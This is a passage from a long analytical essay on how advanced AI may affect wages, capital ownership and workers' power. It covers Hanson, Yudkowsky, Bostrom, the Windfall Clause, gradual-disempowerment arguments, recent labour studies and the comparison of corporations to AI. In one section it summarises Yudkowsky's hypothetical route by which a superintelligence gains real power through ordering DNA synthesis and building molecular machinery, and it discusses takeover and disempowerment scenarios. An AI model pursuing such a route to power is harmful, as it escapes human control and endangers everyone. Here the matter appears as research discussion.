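| Year | Price of the machine | Yearly cost of using it | Worker's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $159,000 | $36,000 |
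| 2 | $200,000 | $79,000 | $38,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 | $25,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10 | $12,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Interest rates would probably jump when growth did, which could delay the fall in wages by a couple of years but would not slow it once it began. On Hanson's figures, economic growth would rise from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output would double every 18 months. Someone whose investments provide $2,000 a year to spend in year 4, and who keeps the same share of the economy's capital, would have about $30,000 to spend in year 10. Someone who started with only a job would have $5,000.

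In a more realistic version, Hanson let machines take over jobs one kind at a time. Because each job makes the others more valuable, a machine that takes one job raises pay in the jobs that remain, and wages keep growing until machines do most of the work. The change could still be abrupt, and in one illustration machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. He also allowed that if services customers want only from humans kept even a small fixed share of output, wages would grow with the economy again.

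Hanson wrote that income per person could rise rapidly if humans kept a constant fraction of capital. This condition concerns humans as a whole, and his equations don't distinguish rich people from poor people, so they cannot show what happens to a family with no capital.

### Hot dogs and buns

In the summer of 2013, five years after the financial crisis, US unemployment was still above 7% and journalists were blaming robots. Yudkowsky (2013) replied with *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, a long dialogue between himself and an imaginary questioner.

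Yudkowsky used a simple example to show how automation can leave everyone employed. If a hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, 30 units produce 10 of each. If automation then cuts the labour in a hot dog to 1 unit, the same output needs only 20 units. The other 10 can make 5 more hot dogs and 5 more buns, so the economy produces 15 of each and everybody still has work. He pointed out that this had happened in farming, which once employed 95% of people and now employs about 2% in developed countries, without leaving the other 93% unemployed.

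He concluded that if workers weren't finding new jobs in 2013, something other than automation had changed. He suspected several causes, including central banks that had let total spending collapse, licensing rules that kept people out of trades, and benefit cut-offs that punished poor people for earning more. Germany had about twice as many robots per person as the United States, and its unemployment had fallen from 11% to 5% between 2006 and 2012.

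The lunch example leaves out who eats the additional food. If the owner of the hot-dog stand keeps all of it, output has risen by half and everyone has a job, but the workers eat no more than before. Full employment therefore doesn't resolve a complaint about ownership.

It also leaves out time, and the economist Tyler Cowen objected to that. *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution*, by the Mother Jones blogger Kevin Drum, quotes him noting that the machines of the Industrial Revolution got going in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw no big wage gains until the 1840s. Cowen called this more than 50 years of labour-market problems from automation. Yudkowsky added the objection to his post, along with a reply from a commenter called Brett, who wrote that steam power had not spread to most British industries until the 1830s and 1840s. If so, wage gains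 took so long because automation was slow, rather than because displaced workers were slow to find new jobs.

Brett's point may hold for the British economy as a whole, but it doesn't hold for the trade that mechanised first. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) found in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. The new factories were also unhealthy and closely supervised. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for workers or enough hiring in related industries. Yudkowsky is right about the four centuries of re-employment, but a weaver in 1800 would not have lived to benefit.

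Drum himself objected that machines would now take over mental work as well as manual work. He also expected the change to be much faster, so there might be hardly any human work left by the time wages were due to recover. He wanted people to start planning how to "divvy up" the output. Yudkowsky answered that such a change was possible, but that a prediction about the future could not explain unemployment in 2013.

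Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and regular on LessWrong, made a different objection. Earlier machines had replaced muscle, Gwern wrote, and people could move on to work that needed a mind. Now machines were replacing intelligence too, and economic theory does not guarantee that every person has a skill worth paying for. Gwern complained that Yudkowsky had not dealt with the economists who made this argument seriously, such as Erik Brynjolfsson. Yudkowsky called it the most impressive case for the other side he had seen, but still asked why the problem would have started just then, when plenty of cooking, cleaning and driving remained to be done.

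Events supported him on that narrow question. US unemployment fell to 3.5% by late 2019 without any retreat from automation. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019) found that worldwide employment rates were no worse than in the past, suggesting that economies were creating jobs about as fast as they automated them.

In the exchange with Gwern, Yudkowsky also expressed concern about distribution. He wrote that he would favour a basic income, and would favour abolishing taxes on the poorest fifth even more, because he worried about bargaining power and how gains were shared. He did not think these worries had much to do with AI.

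### An explosion before the layoffs

Yudkowsky did not extend the hot-dog argument to machines that could do everything. He pointed to horses, which the car had put permanently out of work. He deferred to Hanson's model for a world in which machine intelligence gradually passed one level of human ability after another, but he did not expect progress to be that gradual.

He assumed that only a very general AI could take over most human work, and that such an AI could also set off the intelligence explosion Good had described. Businesses take years to adopt a technology, but an AI rewriting its own code would not have to wait for them. So he guessed that it would far surpass human ability before less capable machines had time to put people out of work. He called this guess "moderately strong" and referred readers to a technical paper in which he had tried to estimate how quickly an AI would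 improve.

Hanson had been disputing this with Yudkowsky for years. In their blog debate, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results secret, and emerges with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to believe such a business plan. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who had set out to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software had not made his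 engineers cleverer, whereas an AI could make itself cleverer.

The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky had large implications for wages. If advanced AI spread through many firms, as Hanson expected, workers would face years in which their pay depended on what machines cost, whereas Yudkowsky's view implied that those years would never come.

One commenter argued that most paid work, mental or physical, is a series of routine tasks that narrow software, robots and better logistics could handle without general intelligence. The commenter added that unemployment of 20% or 30% would be a crisis, so a crisis would not require automating everything. Another recalled Vernor Vinge's joke that a robot able to clean a bachelor's bathroom would mean the Singularity was close. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that a robot with roughly a lizard's general intelligence might manage the bathroom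 and that mass unemployment need not follow. After a further objection, the same person withdrew the claim about unemployment, conceding that a machine that capable could replace so many workers that, if they failed to find new jobs, the result would probably count as mass unemployment. This is a large concession because it allows for widespread job losses from machines nowhere near clever enough to redesign themselves.

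### A machine without an owner

Yudkowsky's imaginary questioner then asked about people who held no shares in the corporations that owned the superintelligences. Yudkowsky answered that the two of them had "substantially different background assumptions". He thought a superintelligence would look for the quickest route to real power rather than trade stocks for its owners from a bank's basement. In the route he sketched, it e-mails DNA sequences to laboratories, assembles the proteins they send back into microscopic machinery, and builds whatever it wants from raw matter. On this view, owning a superintelligence would mean nothing because it would have no use for money.

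The outcome would then depend on how the superintelligence's makers had designed it. If they had built an AI that was kind to humans, "we all live happily ever afterward". If they had failed, the machine would take people apart for their atoms, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He could see no outcome in which superintelligences did all the janitors' work while poor people stood about without jobs. He wrote that asking what a superintelligence would do to the labour market was like asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the United States and China.

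If those are the only two endings, time spent on wages or share ownership is time taken from making the good ending more likely. The argument is consistent, and it explains why people who cared about the poor could still ignore the subject. But it assumes a superintelligence would be either kind to everybody or indifferent to everybody. The post leaves out a machine that is built to obey its designers and does so. Whoever controlled such a machine would decide what everyone else received. Ownership also matters on Yudkowsky's own premises, because he held that the outcome depended on the exact design of the first self-improving AI, and the people who pay for an AI have a good deal of say over its design.

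Another reader asked Yudkowsky why he had bothered with the topic. He said he wanted to counter the idea that MIRI existed to look gravely concerned about anything called AI risk, and he also wanted to lure young economists into studying self-improving AI. The reader concluded that it was safe to keep ignoring the topic of AI and unemployment.

### Bostrom's trillionaires

Nick Bostrom discussed wages and capital at greater length in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) on what would happen if no single AI took control. Following Hanson closely, he argued that wages would fall to the cost of the machine substitute, perhaps below what a human needs to survive. He compared workers with American horses, whose numbers fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s, but noted that humans, unlike horses, own capital. Capital had long received roughly 30% of world income and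 workers the rest. If machines did all the work, capital's share would approach 100% of a vastly larger total, and even people with modest pension funds could become rich.

Bostrom noticed the people Hanson's equations left out. He wrote that 30% of Danes and Swedes had negative wealth, many of them young people with student loans. He thought charity or taxation could support them, because the sums would be trivial compared with the new wealth. A single country might give everyone on Earth a generous living wage for the share of income that many governments already spent on foreign aid. He may be right about the cost, but a low cost is weak evidence that anyone would pay. Rich countries could already afford to relieve far more poverty than they do, and workers who had lost their jobs would also have lost the power to strike.

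A LessWrong reading group discussed the chapter in January 2015. Its notes, *Superintelligence 17*, include a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18 and temporarily bar them from selling it. The proposer compared this to land reform in Latin America, with stock in place of land. The idea is close to what a socialist would ask for, though it appears in the notes only as one option that people tended to overlook. The notes also include a quotation from Cowen, who expected that machines would always need human partners. In his view, people good at working with machines would become extremely rich, and many others would earn a fair living as something like their personal servants.

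Some later writers doubt that owning capital would protect people even if everyone had some. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that even if humanity owned the capital at the start of a competitive AI economy, it would not by default go on living comfortably off its investments. Bostrom had earlier noted that an investor who is both skilled and rich can earn more than one who is only rich, so clever machines might grow their wealth faster than humans could.

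### The premises in 2026

The forecasts can now be compared with more than a decade of events. Companies own the most capable AI systems and sell access to them. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. None of today's systems is a superintelligence in Yudkowsky's sense, so the claim that such a machine would escape its owners' control has not been tested. But for as long as AI has been able to do valuable office work, its owners have controlled its profits and the rules for its use.

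So far, events have also not followed the order he expected, in which an AI able to do most mental work would race ahead before the economy could absorb it. Instead, offices adopted AI systems while they were still improving, and the developers now use them to help write the next generation. That is an early form of the loop he described, but it is running inside companies with customers and rivals. Several firms in the United States and China sell broadly similar systems, which looks more like Hanson's picture of insights leaking between firms than like UberTool. Hanson was wrong about the route, since nobody has uploaded a person, but he had said in a footnote that his advice on saving would be the same if AI came first.

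ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had an estimated 100 million users within two months, but handing a whole job to a machine can take far longer. The economist Michael Webb told 80,000 Hours about a monopoly company that took 90 years to adopt full automation after it was invented. That lag supports Yudkowsky's belief that businesses change slowly, and it gives an intelligence explosion time to happen before they adapt. But people can lose work or bargaining power in the years before the explosion, and economists are still measuring how much of that AI has caused. Cold Takes' *Technological unemployment AI vs most important century AI how far apart* considers how long this period might last and what people might do in it, such as interviewing neighbours, working on picturesque small farms, and supplying training data for AIs where they struggle. The post argues that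 such jobs could pay well if automation made the rest of the economy rich.

If an AI improves itself far beyond human ability in the next few years, the question of who has a job may come to seem as minor as Yudkowsky thought, despite the slow start. In 2013 he wrote that he did not expect AI to become a significant cause of unemployment within 15 years, a forecast that runs until 2028. The belief that only two endings are possible has lost the most support, and some people who still expect an explosion have dropped it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a superintelligence that does what people want would solve only some of the problems it brings, and that agreements to share power, in particular, would have to be in place before it arrived. Economists have also answered Yudkowsky's call for them to work on the subject. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic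 Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed a body of research on AI and growth large enough that the review needed revising two years later.

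## How did AI risk researchers come to study wages and power?

Economists discussed lost jobs at the Asilomar conference in January 2017, less than four years after Yudkowsky, in his Anti-FAQ, had set aside the question of who would own superintelligent machines. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, organised the conference and invited lawyers, philosophers and economists as well as AI researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that most of the economists there thought technological unemployment was real, important and already under way.

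Alexander also thought, half-jokingly, that the subject gave researchers who found superintelligence embarrassing an acceptable reason to attend. They could tell their colleagues they were going to hear about jobs, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, even though the organisers had scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of the programme.

Some of the economists cited Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had compared parts of the United States that adopted many industrial robots with parts that adopted few. In the version Alexander quoted, each extra robot eliminated about seven jobs, and one more robot per thousand workers cut wages by 1.2% to 1.6%. The wage estimate was down to about 0.4% in the version a journal published in 2020.

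Another economist refined the comparison between workers and horses that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both used. The stirrup made horses more useful, and railways took over their long journeys, yet the number of horses kept rising until after the car arrived. The fact that horses had stayed in work through many earlier inventions therefore did not show that they would survive the next one, and a pessimist could say the same about workers and AI.

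The proposed remedies were weaker. Many participants wanted to teach unemployed truck drivers to program. Alexander wondered how that would work when 30% to 50% of pupils fail high-school algebra, but the panel moved on before he could ask. Programming later became one of the first office skills that AI could perform well. The conference also debated a set of principles, including one that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. Alexander called most of them "generic platitudes", and this one did not specify who would pay, how much or when.

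### A pledge to share extreme profits

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried to supply those details. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise, well before any of them was close to earning gigantic profits, to give away a large part of those profits. A longer report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out the design. Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI helped fund the report, and Bostrom commented on a draft, so the idea came from the centre of the AI risk communities.

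A windfall here means yearly profits above roughly 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned so much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output.

Their illustrative scale works like income tax. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If the world produces $100 trillion a year, a little less than it does now, the thresholds are $100 billion, $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

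| Company's yearly profit | Sum owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $500 billion | $4 billion | 0.8% |
| $1 trillion | $9 billion | 0.9% |
| $2 trillion | $209 billion | 10.5% |
| $10 trillion | $1,809 billion | 18.1% |
| $20 trillion | $6,809 billion | 34.0% |

The company earning $2 trillion pays nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% ($9 billion) on the next $900 billion, and 20% ($200 billion) on the last $1 trillion.

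Companies might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall remains unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million, some 60% more than the most generous corporate donor had given in cash in 2015. The low expected cost also helps under American law, which lets directors make gifts that seem reasonable at the time.

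The amount owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. If one firm earns $10 trillion, it owes $1.8 trillion. If ten firms earn $1 trillion each, they owe $90 billion in total, a twentieth as much, although just as many people may have lost their jobs. If a hundred firms earn $100 billion each, they owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues thought AI might tend towards a few dominant firms, but conceded that economists were far from agreeing on this. Competition could also pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which would leave no windfall to share, and displaced workers would have no income to spend on the cheaper goods.

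The money was meant partly as "unemployability insurance" for people whom nobody would hire, and it could do a great deal of good. But O'Keefe and colleagues also hoped that the payments would reduce "popular political pressure for drastic responses", and the longer report suggested that governments might be less likely to overtax or seize a company that had signed. Bismarck had similar reasons for giving German workers insurance in the 1880s.

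O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that a tax, the obvious alternative to the Clause, might be better overall. They defended the Clause because it required persuading only a few firms, not a majority of voters, and because the money could cross borders. They admitted that companies might use accounting tricks or break their word, and that careful drafting would only partly prevent this.

OpenAI's history suggests they were right to worry. From 2019 its first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and instead gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. The Clause would be harder to drop, because a signatory would owe the money to an outside body that could sue for it.

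Other researchers took up the idea. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies racing to build transformative AI, and points out that if they all pledge part of the prize, they could have less reason to cut corners on safety because there is less to win. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues, more as a labour-focused critic would, that sharing profits acknowledges the human work behind AI, including centuries of writing and art in its training data. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a trust that would hold the money for all of humanity and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest.

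### Losing power without a rebellion

All of these schemes assume that somebody will still be obliged to keep the promise when the money arrives. Two works published in 2025 gave reasons to doubt that assumption. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already described existential risk in a way that could include their argument.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished two routes to catastrophe. In the "decisive" route, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" route, smaller harms from AI build up and weaken institutions, markets and trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. The smaller harms she lists include surveillance, disinformation, discrimination and the displacement of workers.

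Bostrom had classed even major recessions as endurable, but Kasirzadeh argued that harms humanity could survive one at a time might not be survivable together. She therefore disputed the sharp distinction that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had drawn in 2023, when he said that Gebru's concerns about AI were not as "existentially serious" as his own. But Kasirzadeh described how this could happen without estimating its likelihood, and she left it to others to work out how to tell when a critical threshold was near.

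In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) described how people could lose power more slowly, without a final shock. They thought economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but more because firms and states cannot run without them. Pay for labour accounts for about 60% of American output, and consumer spending for about 70%, so companies need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

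Suppose AI systems become a cheaper way to do each of these jobs. A company that keeps its staff loses business to one that doesn't, so employers may dismiss people without wishing them harm. As wages fall, workers have less to spend, and firms sell more to one another and less to the public. Governments collect their taxes from AI companies, so they lose little by neglecting schools or ignoring voters, and they have automated police if people protest.

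The remedies face the same difficulty. A government could tax the AI companies and pay everybody an income, which would prevent poverty as long as it kept paying. But citizens would now depend on the state they once funded, and the companies would have plenty of money to lobby against the tax. People might live comfortably, or they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI-run businesses could use more profitably. Either way, they would have lost the means to change course, which is why Kulveit and colleagues counted the outcome as an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone.

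Three months later, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reached much the same conclusion in their series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) by comparing AI with oil. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have poorer citizens and worse governments than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the "resource curse". A ruler who can live off oil gains little by educating the population. They argued that, in the same way, a state or company that earns its money from AI would have little reason to invest in people. Part of the series reworks an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, whose main point was that AI able to replace workers would not only widen the gap between rich and poor but also weaken society's incentive to care about humans at all.

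Between 1995 and 2014, the oil states Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per head a year from natural resources. Yet between 1971 and 2010, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births to 9 in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cited, think credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's into building welfare states. Norway did better than either country because it was already a stable democracy with competent officials when it found oil.

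These cases weaken the idea that people who lose their economic usefulness must be neglected. Drago and Laine answered that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that AI surveillance and armed drones would make revolt much less of a threat, so other countries could not follow Oman's route. Their first point is a good reason to strengthen democracies early. The second is speculative, though it fits with how AI could replace police and soldiers.

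They also gave a way to tell whether their warning is coming true. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If the share from company taxes rises towards those levels while the share from wage taxes shrinks, the incentives are changing.

Both the accumulative and the gradual scenario assume continued progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them for this, arguing that older stories about a Singularity also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls while people are still needed for much of the work, the scenarios lead only to ordinary job losses, which are serious but reversible.

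### What trade unionists already knew

Trade unionists have made part of this argument for more than a century. "Solidarity Forever", an American union anthem written in 1915, includes the line "without our brain and muscle not a single wheel can turn". A strike works when an employer loses more by doing without the workers than by paying them more. Karl Marx saw that machines could reduce the employer's loss, and in *Capital* (1867) he called machinery the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expected unions to lose leverage once employers could use AI instead of workers.

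In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell also linked work to democracy. He argued that coal miners and railway workers helped to win welfare states and the vote because they could cut off a country's energy. Oil needs fewer workers and flows through pipelines, so its supply was harder to stop, and Mitchell used this to show how workers lost their power over rulers. Drago and Laine later used oil to show why rulers neglect citizens.

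The 2025 works extended the argument to a larger scale. A weaver replaced by a machine might find another trade, or her children might. Kulveit and colleagues imagined machines that could take over the next trade as well, leaving workers no jobs from which to strike. They also traced the loss of power beyond the workplace to the army, the police and the tax office. Marx expected the owners of machines to gain what workers lost, but Kulveit and colleagues thought the owners might lose control too, by handing over decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors.

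Their account leaves out people who already have no work to withhold. Pensioners cannot strike effectively, yet many democracies spend more on them than on any other group. Votes, family ties and a sense of what people deserve evidently matter too. A defender could reply that pensioners vote in states that other people's work still pays for, and that nobody has yet seen a democracy where most people do not work. But the example shows that the incentive to look after people can last for some time after they stop working, perhaps long enough for a country to write protections into law.

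For unions, the practical conclusion would be to bargain now, while employers still need staff, but neither work gave this much attention. Kulveit and colleagues briefly mentioned tools for collective bargaining as a possible remedy, and concluded that nobody had a plausible plan for preventing the outcome. Drago and Laine wanted to slow the replacement of workers, and listed union pressure among the things that could do so. Their closing advice was for officials, think tanks, AI company staff, investors and ambitious young people (whom they urged to found companies), but they had none for people who might organise their existing workplaces.

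### Six risks to workers, and the case for ownership

A more direct appeal came from outside the AI risk communities. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), three researchers in economics and computing, complained that AI safety concentrated on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic attacks while neglecting livelihoods. They named six risks:

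1. Companies race to release unfinished systems and leave society to deal with the consequences, including jobs too insecure for people to plan their savings.
2. Automation moves faster than workers can retrain, and widens the gap between high-skilled and low-skilled workers.
3. A few firms and their investors take the gains, and workers lose bargaining power.
4. Poorer countries come to depend on AI that richer countries own and regulate.
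5. Students and researchers learn less when AI does the thinking, and AI-written text is hard to detect.
6. Companies train AI on writers' and artists' work without permission or fair payment, then compete with them.

The list mixes different problems. The fifth is mainly about education, and the second conflicts with studies that Hazra and colleagues cited. One found that better-paid occupations were more exposed to AI, and another found that even the most successful freelancers lost out. Skill may not protect people from AI as it did from earlier machines. The third and sixth are the strongest, because they concern who holds power and who gets paid.

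Hazra and colleagues recommended better unemployment insurance, retraining, open training data, royalties for creators and a larger role for unions in policy. They rejected a general slowdown because development might move elsewhere. Some people think AI safety should deal only with catastrophe, and Hazra and colleagues replied, drawing on Kasirzadeh's distinction, that falling prosperity and growing division could accumulate into one. This gives AI safety researchers a reason to care about jobs that fits their existing concerns, but it makes the case for helping workers depend on a contested forecast. People who lose their livelihoods have a claim to help whether or not civilisation is at risk.

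A socialist objection to most of these proposals is that they pay people without giving them any say. It applies well to the Windfall Clause, which lets a company decide whom to replace and then sends money to the public through a separate body. The designers wanted that body to be accountable, but also to suit companies so that they would sign. Workers would have no seat on the board and no veto over automation.

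The objection is less fair to the later work. Even the Clause had a variant in which a company would issue shares to a non-profit, and Drago and Laine suggested a national fund that would hold public stakes in highly automated companies and pay part of its returns to citizens. They doubted basic income because people would depend on the goodwill of whoever paid it, and because a country that taxed AI heavily to fund it could fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar point about dependence on the state. So by 2025 some AI risk researchers had come to share the critics' view that an income is not the same as power. They still had fewer proposals for how workers might gain power, and public shares would help only if the public could vote them.

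### What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment, and none of this requires that it has. The evidence of smaller effects is mixed and depends on which workers economists study.

The clearest early losses were among freelancers, whom clients can stop hiring at short notice. Hazra and colleagues cited a 2024 study by Demirci and co-authors, which found that after ChatGPT appeared, online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. Posts for making images fell by 17% after image generators arrived. But a freelance marketplace is a small, unusual part of the economy, and some clients may have moved their work elsewhere.

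Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied ordinary employees in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They grouped occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age from before ChatGPT's release into 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after they accounted for firm-wide changes. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay changed little. The study cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's post-pandemic hiring boom.

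Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and journalists, and matched the answers to official records of earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, but the data ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI for help with tasks and few employers had handed whole jobs over to it. Danish employers may also behave differently from American ones.

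In March 2026 the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which used American household survey data and measured exposure partly by how people used Anthropic's own AI. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. Young people seemed to be finding jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often, but that result was barely distinguishable from chance. Anthropic sells AI to employers, so it has an interest in the answer. Unemployment figures also miss people who stop looking for work or take a worse job than they would otherwise have had.

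The two American studies are more compatible than they appear from their headlines. Employers can shrink a department by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone, and total unemployment barely changes. In April 2025, Drago and Laine described this as the first stage of what they called "pyramid replacement", in which AI takes over the most junior work and employers stop recruiting before they lay people off. The payroll figures match that stage, but most of the decline had already happened when Drago and Laine wrote, and the later stages remain a forecast.

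Steady wages are weaker evidence against the pessimists than they seem. Kulveit and colleagues drew a curve much like Hanson's, in which wages grow at first and collapse before automation is complete. An economist would therefore expect stable wages in 2026 whether AI was going to remain a useful tool or was a few years from replacing the people who use it.

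## Is fear of superintelligence really a fear of capitalism?

Critics on the left have often answered warnings about superintelligence by saying that it already exists, in the form of the corporation. This answer conflates three claims. The first is that companies resemble the runaway machines of AI risk writing because they pursue a single goal to everyone else's detriment. The second is that technology executives fear such machines because they expect a machine to behave as they do. The third is that competition for profit makes AI dangerous. Any one of these could be true if the other two were false, and the third has the best evidence.

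### Companies as slow AI

In December 2010 the science fiction novelist Charles Stross wrote a blog post about why so many voters feel powerless. He blamed corporations, which the law treats as persons although they don't share human priorities. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quotes his description of a world arranged for "non-human entities with non-human goals". Corporations can reward the executives who serve them and sue people who get in their way, and Stross compared the result to the aftermath of an alien invasion.

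Peter Frase (2010), in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*, liked the argument but thought its real subject was capitalism. In *Capital*, Marx described investors who buy goods only to sell them for more money. If £100 becomes £110, the £110 must then grow in turn, and the process has no natural end. An investor in this process acts as what Marx called "capital personified", whatever his private preferences. Frase added that a robot takeover was a better comparison than an alien invasion, because people had built the system that ruled them.

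Seven years later, Stross made the comparison with AI explicit in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a German hackers' congress in December 2017, where he called companies "very old, very slow" AIs. AI risk writers often illustrate the danger with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually uses up all the metal in the solar system. Stross argued that every company, whatever its official purpose, has a similar goal of bringing in revenue, because otherwise it goes bust or a bigger company buys it. Companies usually do this by selling things, but sometimes they change the world so that the money arrives anyway. His example was the car industry, which lobbied alongside oil companies and road builders for laws and cities that suited cars. Road accidents were killing about 1.25 million people a year.

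Stross exaggerated when he said this toll rivalled that of the First World War, which killed around two million soldiers a year. He also did not separate the deaths that lobbying caused from those that would happen in any country where people drive.

He had better evidence on how well governments control companies. Brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra in the 1930s, and seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. Governments made such features compulsory, and driving became much safer. Other rules came too late. The European Union didn't make websites warn visitors about tracking cookies until 2011, when companies already had other ways to track them. Europe's highest court ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company began, and in the meantime taxi drivers had to earn a living while Uber undercut them.

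Stross admitted that real companies differ from paperclip maximisers because they have several goals, including profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. For workers, a more important difference is that companies still need staff, who can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist. Stross noted that companies keep a person only while that person does the job more efficiently than software. If AI systems replaced most employees, as Kulveit and colleagues feared, companies would lose one of the main restraints that stop them behaving like paperclip maximisers. The analogy is therefore a good reason to worry about what companies would do with powerful AI, rather than a reason to ignore it.

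### Chiang's strawberry fields

A few days before Stross's talk, BuzzFeed News published the best-known version of the argument, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017). It opens with Elon Musk's hypothetical AI, which is given the job of picking strawberries, redesigns itself to pick more of them, and ends by destroying civilisation so that it can cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, and asked why many technologists don't. He answered that they already knew organisations like it, because start-ups also try to grow exponentially, ignore the damage and hope to destroy every competitor.

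Chiang thought the idea of a superintelligence was too vague for anybody to predict what one would be like. It might be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody can understand. Out of all the possibilities, Silicon Valley had imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism".

He also found it odd that such a clever machine would never question whether strawberry fields were a good idea. Most adults have this ability, which he called "insight". The people who run companies may have it, he argued, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. That left supervision of companies to governments, which had barely regulated the internet. Chiang's clearest example of harm to workers was Uber. When it wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. He thought it ironic that technologists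 hoped to make AI "friendly" when society had done nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good.

Chiang considered whether technology companies were spreading the fear to distract people from the companies' own conduct. He rejected the idea because Mark Zuckerberg, who had good reason to want a distraction, was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang concluded that the fears were probably sincere. He argued that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expected a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that had been their own attitude, and that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image". He wanted companies to rethink how they practised capitalism without abandoning it.

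That remedy fits badly with his diagnosis, because asking executives to use their own judgment will not achieve much if the market punishes them for doing so.

Two of Chiang's own examples also count against him. He thought it strange that a machine could be brilliant and never question its goal, but he described companies full of intelligent people who could question theirs and mostly don't. If intelligent people in a company can leave its goal unquestioned, so can a machine. His other example was the harmless mathematician. But the machine in Bostrom's 2002 example was also only doing mathematics when it turned the solar system into a calculator, and the story involves no market or rival firm.

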